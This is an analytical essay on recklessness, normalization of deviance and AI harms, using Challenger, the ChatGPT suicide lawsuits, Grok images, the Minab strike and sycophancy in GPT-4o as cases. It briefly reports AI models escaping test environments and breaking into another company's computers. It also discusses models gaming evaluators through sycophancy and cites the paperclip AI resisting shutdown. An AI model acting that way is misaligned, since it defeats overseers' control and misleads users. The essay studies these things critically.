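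The dispute probably makes little difference to the bank executive, because moral doubt is not an excuse on either view. Moller's view gives the executive a reason to fix the lower limits if there is a fair chance that they are seriously unjust and fixing them would cost the bank little. On Harman's view, the executive should fix them if they are unjust, whatever the executive believes.

### The argument in premises

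The charge of recklessness can take the form of an argument about an actor, meaning a person or a company:

1. The actor knew of the risk, usually because someone had warned them.
2. The risk was substantial.
3. The actor set the warning aside and went ahead.
4. Nothing adequate justified doing so.
5. Therefore, the actor was reckless.

The first premise is harder to establish than it looks, because people can hear a warning without believing it. Someone who honestly concludes there is no danger isn't consciously disregarding it, though they may be negligent if their conclusion was unreasonable. This is a problem for critics of AI safety, since the people most dismissive of AI ethics may sincerely think there is nothing to worry about.

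But dismissing a harm, as defined earlier, means refusing to weigh the evidence for it, and people who do that often know they haven't checked. If they also suspect the warning might be right, and what they do next could hurt someone, they meet the first premise.

### A chatbot released after a warning

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot designed to act as a friend. Its safety team simulates long conversations between the chatbot and suicidal teenagers, and finds that the chatbot encourages self-harm in 2% of the conversations. The team expects about 5,000 such conversations in the first month, so the chatbot would encourage self-harm in about 100. The team reports this and asks for six weeks to fix the problem. The managers read the report and release the chatbot on schedule because a rival is about to launch its own.

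These managers are reckless. They knew about the risk, and it was substantial even if the 100 conversations are spread among a million users, because a teenager could die. Beating a rival by six weeks doesn't justify taking that risk. The team's report would also help prove what the managers knew. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites cases in which manufacturers' own risk assessments served as evidence of the hazards they knew about. A company that never tested anything, to avoid creating such evidence, could be negligent or wilfully ignorant instead.

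Changing the facts changes the verdict:

| Change to the facts | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Nobody at the company thinks of the danger, so nobody tests for it. | Negligent, if any reasonable company would have tested |
| An engineer suspects the problem and proposes a one-day test. A manager who shares the suspicion forbids it, so that there will be no record. | Wilfully ignorant if the problem was highly probable, and probably reckless in any case |
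| The team's only warning is that users may find the chatbot's jokes tiresome. | Not reckless, because the risk is trivial |
| The company takes the six weeks, and the fault doesn't appear in 10,000 new test conversations. A user later comes to harm anyway. | Not reckless, because the company took reasonable precautions |
| The chatbot prevents far more suicides than it encourages, its users have no other help, and nobody knows how to make it safer. | Probably not reckless, for the same reason as the surgeon |

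Companies will probably argue that their case resembles the surgeon's. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects developers to claim that the benefits of AI far outweigh even large-scale risks. It objects that the same developers will say they can't predict harm, so we should be wary of assuming that they can predict benefits. Even if the benefits are real, they don't justify a risk that the company could have removed in six weeks, because the surgeon's defence works only when the patient has no safer option.

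The same paper suggests that a developer could defend itself by showing that it had followed industry standards. This would help a company that had no reason to suspect a problem, but much less so the managers in the example, because their staff had told them about a specific fault.

Another possible defence is that users chose the product. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a paper on AI systems that act on people's behalf, argues that users take on some of the responsibility when they make an informed choice about how much risk to accept. This defence is weak if the user is a suicidal teenager, and it doesn't apply if the person harmed never chose the system, like a claimant who loses a benefit because of an automated decision.

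Some US legislators want to make recklessness of this kind a crime. A Senate bill, the *GUARD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would forbid anyone to offer the public a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it induces minors to commit suicide, self-harm or violence, with fines of up to $250,000 per offence. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). The bill does not define "reckless disregard", so courts would probably have to decide how much a company must have known.

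### Why the charge fits companies better than researchers

The third premise assumes that the actor was doing something that created the risk. This is true of a company that releases a chatbot, but usually not of a researcher who chooses a topic. Someone who studies reward hacking and ignores biased credit software has not created the risk of unfair credit limits. Under the Model Penal Code, a failure to act is generally a crime only if the law imposed a duty to act. Morality may demand more than the law does, but we don't usually think a cancer researcher is reckless for not studying malaria. So the thousands of papers in which researchers in one field ignore the other are very weak evidence of recklessness.

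Researchers can be at fault for what they don't know. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes two views of when ignorance is blameworthy. On the first, people are to blame only if they were aware that they ought to find out more. On the second, they are to blame whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Jack Clark complained about policy researchers who never consider present harms. Most of them would probably escape blame on the first view, but on the second, whether they were to blame would depend on why they had never considered those harms.

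Some researchers, however, create risks. An engineer who designs a filter for toxic language, hears that it discriminates against a minority and releases it anyway is in much the same position as the chatbot's managers. An adviser who persuades a government to stop checking for bias is a harder case, since the government makes the final decision. But the adviser helped cause any harm that follows, and the charge of recklessness could fit if the adviser knew the harm was likely.

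Dismissing a harm is also different from ranking it lower or leaving it to others. Imagine an emergency doctor has one patient with a heart attack and another with an injured wrist. The doctor could sensibly examine both and treat the heart attack first, or send the second patient to a fracture clinic. But declaring the wrist fine without examining it would be dismissing the injury, which is bad practice even if the wrist turns out to be fine.

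Leaving a harm for others to deal with is reasonable only if they can. A safety researcher can usually leave credit software to the people who specialise in it. A company that closes its ethics team and expects outsiders to find the faults in its products has a much weaker case, especially if the outsiders can't see its data.

Ranking harms by severity is a good way for people to divide their efforts among problems they didn't cause, but it doesn't excuse causing one. A bank can't defend unfair credit limits by pointing out that human extinction would be worse.

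### The same charge against people who dismiss extinction risk

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, makes the opposite accusation, against people who dismiss existential risk from AI. He argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He applies this principle to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and called warnings of existential risk "fearmongering narratives". Leading scientists such as Stuart Russell had raised the concern, and Price argues that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to rule it out. He calls the editorial's dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

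Price compares disregarding the risk from AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned that seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. Even that risk, applied to eight billion people, amounts to an average of 800 deaths.

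The aviation figure is hard to apply because it is a risk per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. A risk of 1 in 10 million for each new model is very different from the same risk over a century.

A more general objection is known as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities of disaster are enough, anyone could block any project by claiming that it might destroy the world. Price replies that we should rely on the expertise of the people who raise a concern, and that the probabilities they give for AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good reply, but it makes the low bar less important, because if the experts are right that the risk is large, we should take it seriously by ordinary standards too.

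*Nature* doesn't build AI, so Price's accusation faces the same difficulty as the charge against researchers. He answers that AI, unlike the shuttle programme, had no institution responsible for judging the danger, so the responsibility fell on anyone with enough influence over the debate. That is a reasonable extension of the idea, though it uses "reckless" more loosely than criminal law does. If the editors of *Nature* are responsible for the dangers they dismiss, so are influential people in AI safety who dismiss discrimination or wrongful arrests.

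Critics of AI safety have sometimes dismissed its concerns. Bristow and colleagues cite one who called fears about advanced AI "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have, compared with "the actual agonies of the present".

The two charges therefore have the same form, but their second premises need different evidence. Present harms have already happened, so people who dismiss them are ignoring records of actual cases. Nobody has observed an extinction, so the case for that risk depends on expert judgment and indirect evidence, such as the models that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. But extinction would be far worse and irreversible, so people who dismiss it need to be extremely confident that the experts are wrong. Price's principle doesn't justify dismissing present harms, because a harm that is certain to occur is not improbable enough to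 ignore. Price asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of harm.

The charge of recklessness about extinction is strongest against companies that build systems they themselves consider dangerous. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) observes that the leading AI companies speak openly about the risks they perceive, which makes it hard for them to deny that they knew. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* makes the accusation in its title. The companies' best defence is that, like a surgeon, they have no safer option, because if one company stopped, less careful rivals would carry on. That defence weakened somewhat when the heads of rival companies backed a slowdown in September 2026.

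## How tolerated harms affect an organisation's safety practice

An organisation that ignores a warning without serious consequences may find the next one easier to ignore. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a warning sign as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. This is probably the best explanation of how dismissing present harms could make an AI company careless about catastrophic ones. But there is still little evidence that it happens at AI companies. Accidents in older industries also show that a company can get better at preventing minor injuries while missing the danger of a major explosion.

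### How NASA came to accept a warning sign

Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 despite its engineers' warnings. The shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. The process had roughly four steps:

1. **A warning sign appears.** Engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring. They tested the part and thought they knew what had happened. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they also used a heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant.
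2. **Nothing terrible follows.** The shuttle kept coming back. When the erosion recurred, a second O-ring behind the first kept the gas in.
3. **The threshold moves.** NASA could have stopped flying and redesigned the joint, but it waived its requirements for the O-rings, so that a little erosion became acceptable. Vaughan told Retro Report that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".
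4. **People who warn lose standing.** The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in freezing weather. NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe. Now the engineers had to prove that this one was unsafe, and they didn't have the data.

A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, after 24 safe ones. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as NASA's engineers thought, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, which was management's figure, the chance was almost 100%. The safe flights were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely on management's figure as on the engineers', which is very little reason to believe management.

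Vaughan concluded that the launch was a terrible mistake, not misconduct. In a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes, she writes that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because the engineers' analysis and the safe flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly. Her conclusion is a problem for anyone who uses *Challenger* as an example of recklessness, as Huw Price does. If Vaughan is right, NASA's managers had sincerely stopped believing in the risk, and were at most negligent. Normalization could therefore make an organisation more dangerous while making its staff less reckless.

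Knowing about the process doesn't seem to be enough to stop it. In 2003, when Vaughan's book had been in print for seven years, NASA lost another shuttle, *Columbia*, after a piece of foam hit its wing. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that many parts of the shuttle had problems on every mission, so neither eroded O-rings nor loose foam stood out as a sign of danger.

### Applying the idea to AI companies

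Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are in the same position as NASA before the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. They compare that disaster with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, and identify four conditions that lead organisations to accept more and more risk.

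Four problems can weaken an organisation's safety practice. The first is pressure to deliver, which AI companies face from each other and from the rivalry between the United States and China. The second is false assurance from past success, as when a company treats the uneventful release of one model as evidence that the next will be safe. The third is that information doesn't reach the people who need it. Operators at Three Mile Island were used to handling faults informally, without reporting them, and Barkett and colleagues suspect that AI safety researchers' findings often fail to reach or influence the people who decide on releases. The fourth is that independent oversight weakens. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and AI companies mostly write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

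The comparison is plausible, but Barkett and colleagues chose three cases that all ended in disaster. They acknowledge that such cases can show how the process works but not how often it ends badly. Many organisations are under pressure to deliver and never have a catastrophe. They also admit that their evidence from AI companies, such as the resignations of safety researchers and the repeated rewriting of safety policies, would look much the same if the companies were learning from experience.

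The timing of changes to a company's safety rules may show whether it is learning or normalizing deviance. A company that is learning would change its rules when it discovers something new about a danger, while one that is normalizing deviance would loosen them when a rival releases something. For example, it would be a bad sign if a company dropped a test a week after a competitor's launch without having learned anything new about the risk. Nobody seems to have done this analysis systematically, although the companies publish most of the policies it would require.

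A bigger difficulty for the case against dismissing AI ethics is that an unfair credit limit isn't a small version of losing control of an AI system, in the way that an eroded O-ring was a small version of the failure that destroyed *Challenger*. A much closer parallel to the O-rings is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. If OpenAI came to regard such escapes as routine, Vaughan's account would apply almost exactly.

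Tolerating an unfair credit model would have a similar effect only if it changed something more general about the organisation. Managers might learn that they can overrule whoever brings them bad news, or the employees most willing to bring it might leave. Both are quite possible, especially at a company that has just closed its ethics team. But Barkett and colleagues don't test either, so it helps to look at cases where AI has already harmed people and a fair amount is known about the decisions behind it.

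### The lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, in *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that OpenAI did not end the conversations.

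In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules in the year before Adam died. Before that, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI first told it to keep such conversations going, and later took suicide off the list of topics it had to refuse. If the allegations are accurate, these changes look a lot like NASA's waiver for the O-rings.

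OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the court that November. It said ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, he had thought about suicide for years before using it, and he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. A rule that keeps a conversation going also isn't necessarily laxer than a flat refusal, which could leave a suicidal teenager with nobody to talk to. OpenAI may have changed its rules for that reason.

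On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Two months later it estimated that 0.15% of its users have conversations in a given week that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.2 million people. Most of them might well have been suicidal without ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't show how many deaths, if any, ChatGPT contributed to. But it does mean that OpenAI could not reasonably treat such conversations as isolated incidents.

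It is less clear what OpenAI knew before Adam's death. If the complaint is right about the 377 flags, software had detected a danger. But the flags alone can't establish recklessness, because they don't show that any employee had read his messages.

More suits have followed. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide. *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the suit as the latest of several such cases, and *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (CBS News) reports that the mother blames the chatbot's design. In July a man with bipolar disorder sued over his own suicide attempt (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs,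 announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The group accuses OpenAI of negligence, which is easier to prove than recklessness.

The number of suits is not very informative by itself, because a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many users who kill themselves, and one well-publicised suit encourages others. How OpenAI's rules changed after the first suit is more informative. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, which looks like learning. In October, seven weeks after the Raines sued, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax many of its restrictions. That could be a sensible response to better safeguards, or OpenAI could have been relaxing them too early because the latest fix seemed to work.

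The launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, links present harms to catastrophic risk more directly. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, into one week to meet the launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. The Raines blame the same hurried launch for ChatGPT's weak safeguards on suicide. If both accounts are right, pressure to meet one deadline harmed both kinds of safety work, and carelessness about suicidal users did not cause the shortened tests.

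### Sexualised images of real people

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had plenty of warning that its chatbot Grok could produce sexual images of real people. In August 2025 it released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting. A reporter at The Verge soon found that it would make topless videos of Taylor Swift without any request for nudity, and consumer groups asked US authorities to investigate.

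In late December users of X, Musk's social network, discovered that they could reply to a woman's photograph and have Grok publicly post an edited version that showed her undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X once sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in underwear and bikinis, and it couldn't tell how many were edits of real photographs, so 3 million is not the number of victims, though even a small fraction of that would be a great many people.

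On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers, who could still use it to cause the same harm. Five days later it announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened formal investigations that month. The Commission was examining, among other things, whether X had assessed the risks before releasing the tool, as European law requires. An investigation is not a finding of fault, but nobody seriously disputes that Grok made sexualised images in large numbers.

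xAI restricted the tool within about three weeks of the outcry. That speed counts against the company, because it could presumably have restricted the tool before the release.

CNN reported, citing people with knowledge of the company, that Musk had resisted tighter limits on Grok and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left shortly before the scandal. If this is true, normalization isn't a very good explanation. xAI was advertising a "spicy" setting, so its staff didn't have to come to accept sexual images gradually. Barkett and colleagues contrast normalization with the older theory that managers behave as "amoral calculators", who knowingly break a safety norm because they benefit. That theory better fits both Grok and the charge of recklessness.

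xAI had also worried people who study catastrophic risk. When it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests, Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, and xAI did publish some results the following month. Still, anyone who had treated xAI's attitude to catastrophic risk as a guide to its attitude to present harms would have been right to worry.

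### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts differ, and AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that there is no final count.

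US databases listed the school's site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been part of one, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base next door, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). A satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to the defense secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026).

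That history resembles normalization. Nobody bombed the site in those years, so the out-of-date record did no visible harm, and each review made it look a little more reliable. The analyst's note is a good example of information not reaching the people who needed it.

Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, at the start of the war, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that information about potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. The US military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90% in recent years. Torpey reports that the team at Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from any such team reviewed the Minab site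 before the strike.

AI's share of the blame is much less certain. The military used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to combine intelligence and recommend targets. Staff entered the school among other candidate targets, and Maven recommended it for the first day. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg, whose investigation Torpey summarises, that some personnel relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag out-of-date records. It is unclear why they expected this. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but didn't directly create targets.

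Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agree that the government is mainly responsible for the data's quality. After the strike, Palantir added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and these have reportedly caught some. Such a check was therefore possible, though this doesn't show that Palantir had promised one.

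The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this, but it had not released them by 26 November. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an officer from outside Central Command submitted them in April and that lawmakers were demanding them by July. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to hold them back until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November. President Trump told reporters in the summer that he didn't think the United States was responsible, according to AP (2026). Cohen's sources say the military's own initial assessment had indicated within a week of the strike that the United States was responsible.

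In September a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had acted "recklessly", "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", which is close to the definition of recklessness in American criminal law. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The finding concerns the people who ordered the strike, and it would still apply if Maven had worked perfectly.

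Militaries made such mistakes long before they had AI. O'Connor recalls that the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed overwhelmed crew members. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the AI's answer afterwards.

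By that standard the months after the strike are worrying. Cohen reports that by early July the military had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, and that only a handful of officers could read the interviews with those involved. A US official answered that the Pentagon's investigation was meant to replace that review. But commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could have used the lessons.

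An episode that came to light in September shows that the same weakness could lead to a confrontation between nuclear powers. A special operations analyst used a chatbot that wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and according to Torpey the US military nearly boarded it. False records and unchecked answers can also kill schoolchildren, and those deaths, unlike unfair credit limits, are a smaller version of the catastrophe such errors could cause.

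### When good figures on minor harms mislead

A company can reduce its minor harms without becoming safer overall, which counts against the claim that neglecting minor harms reliably leads to major ones. BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, is probably the best example. In March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 workers and injured about 180. BP had been pleased with its improving injury rates, but a panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker reported in January 2007 that the company had mistaken those rates for evidence that its American refineries were in good order.

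Injury rates mostly measure accidents such as slips, falls and cuts. A refinery can lower them by handing out gloves and insisting that people hold the handrail, but these measures don't prevent flammable liquid from escaping a tower. At Texas City, workers overfilled a tower during a restart, and the liquid gushed from a stack that was open to the air, then caught fire. The refinery's low injury rate had done harm by giving managers a reason not to worry.

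The US Chemical Safety Board, which also investigated, found eight serious releases of flammable material from the same stack in earlier years. None had led the refinery's owners to replace it. These releases at Texas City were warnings of the kind Vaughan describes, but people had learned to live with them, and counting minor injuries did not help to detect them.

The belief that small accidents predict large ones comes largely from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers often took this to mean that they could prevent deaths by preventing minor accidents of any kind. The safety consultant Fred Manuele has pointed out that nobody can find Heinrich's data, and that serious injuries have often not fallen at the same rate as minor ones.

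Other research partly supports the idea. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore studied more than 25,000 American mining sites in 2018 and found that sites with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later. The two findings are compatible. In a mine, the same loose rock can bruise one worker and kill another, so minor injuries are some indication of the danger of death. Heinrich was writing about accidents of the same kind, whereas a cut hand and an exploding tower are different kinds of accident.

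For AI, this suggests asking whether a present harm shares its causes with the catastrophe people fear. A company could stop its chatbot from using slurs and learn nothing about whether its models will interfere with the software that monitors them. But if it finds that its safeguards fail in long conversations with distressed teenagers, it has reason to check whether they also fail when an AI agent works alone for days.

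### What a company's handling of present harms can reveal

How a company responds to present harms is a fairly good test of how it makes decisions. It shows whether safety staff can delay a release, whether managers act on a report that will cost them money, and whether the company tells the public what went wrong. The same executives usually decide what to do about a dangerous new ability, and they will be under the same pressure from rivals. If they wouldn't delay a release by a few weeks to protect teenagers, they might also refuse to delay one for months over an ambiguous test result.

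The harms a company tolerates are a poor test of whether its technical safeguards against catastrophe work. Those safeguards depend on different research, often by a separate team, and a company might be excellent at preventing one kind of harm and hopeless at preventing the other. Some companies also have a stronger motive to prevent catastrophes, which would ruin them, than to prevent harms to people who can't afford a lawyer.

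A bad record should therefore worry us more than a good record should reassure us. A company that keeps ignoring reports of harm has shown that it can ignore them. A company with few complaints may be careful, but it may also be measuring the wrong thing, as BP did, or have customers who never find out why a computer turned them down.

None of the three AI cases shows that tolerating a present harm made anyone careless about a catastrophic one. The rushed launch of GPT-4o and xAI's record suggest that the two kinds of carelessness can occur together, but competition or a chief executive's temperament could explain both. A better test would compare companies that regulators had forced to fix a present harm with similar companies that had not been forced to. If the first group became more willing to delay the release of their next dangerous model, that would be evidence that habits formed in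 handling present harms carry over to catastrophic ones.

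## How present harms connect to catastrophic ones

Present harms could help cause a catastrophe even if they never changed how any company treats warnings. The fault that makes a system discriminate or flatter people today could make a much more capable system dangerous. Many smaller harms could also accumulate, weakening society until it can't recover from a shock. There is good evidence that present systems have a fault that safety researchers fear in future ones, but correcting it today would leave some of the hardest safety problems unsolved. The evidence for accumulation is much weaker, and people can probably still repair the damage from most present harms.

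### Proxy objectives

Engineers usually can't measure exactly what they want from an AI system, so they train it to pursue a measurable substitute, called a proxy objective. For example, a video service might want its customers to enjoy their evenings, but train its software to maximise the hours they watch.

We can write the proxy as

$$P(x) = V(x) + E(x)$$

Here *x* is an action the system could take, *V* is how good that action would really be, *P* is the score the action gets, and *E* is the error in that score. The system picks the action with the highest *P*, which may not have the highest *V*.

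Suppose a chatbot can give an honest answer worth 8 points or a flattering answer worth 5. If users rate the honest answer correctly but overrate the flattering one by 4, the scores are 8 and 9, and training favours flattery. A more capable chatbot could do worse, because it can consider more answers and is more likely to find one that users greatly overrate. An answer worth 1 that users overrate by 10 would score 11 and beat both.

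The best-known thought experiment about AI catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh (2024) recounts in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also involves a badly chosen objective. Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill everyone to prevent them from switching it off, or to turn their bodies into paperclips. Its makers presumably wanted some paperclips and a world to use them in, but the objective they specified didn't include preserving that world.

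Both AI ethics and AI safety can learn from cases in which a proxy has already hurt people.

### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Many US health systems offer extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial software to decide who would benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such algorithm, which affected millions of patients. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

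The algorithm predicted how much a patient's health care would cost, not how ill the patient was. Sicker patients often cost more, but American health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, because Black patients have less access to care. Suppose one patient needs $10,000 of care next year but struggles to get appointments and receives only $7,000 worth. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will rank that patient below someone who needs $8,000 of care and gets all of it.

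Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Nobody had to write prejudice into the software for this to happen. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a conventional evaluation would have approved the model, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. The fault was in choosing cost as the target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that switching to a more direct measure of medical need makes such algorithms both fairer and more accurate.

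An ethics researcher would call this racial discrimination, and a safety researcher would call it a misspecified objective. Both descriptions are right, and the same fix would satisfy both researchers.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

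Late in training, OpenAI's software scores a model's answers using several reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

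Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

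The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. A model that had learned to win users' approval would do well in it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's tendency to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of giving better answers.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to:

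- test for sycophancy before releases
- treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers look good
- give more weight to expert testers' impressions
- let some volunteers try new models early
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI was probably not reckless by the legal test described earlier, because a few testers' sense that something was off is much vaguer than a report that a chatbot encourages self-harm in 2% of conversations. Negligence is easier to argue, since the company knew that sycophancy was a risk and had no release test for it. OpenAI also conceded that it reviewed a model's general behaviour less rigorously than the dangers it formally tracked, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. So its checks for catastrophic risks did not protect users from this harm.

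### Measurements of sycophancy in 2026

Later research suggests that the April update was an extreme case of a common problem. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time. Reddit users sometimes misjudge these conflicts, but probably not in half of such cases.

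Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a less flattering version. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. People still trusted sycophantic models more and were keener to use them again, so companies have little commercial reason to fix them.

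In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared a model's accuracy with users' approval of it. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and then argued with it about factual questions. It was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree at almost any cost. Participants who talked to the accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Accuracy was measured on a separate test, not in the participants' own conversations about topics such as the four-day week, so people weren't knowingly choosing falsehoods. But a company that relied on their ratings would have picked one of the less accurate versions.

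The same study gives some reason for optimism, because users didn't rate the extremely agreeable version higher than the ordinary one. There may therefore be a limit to how much flattery a company can profitably build in.

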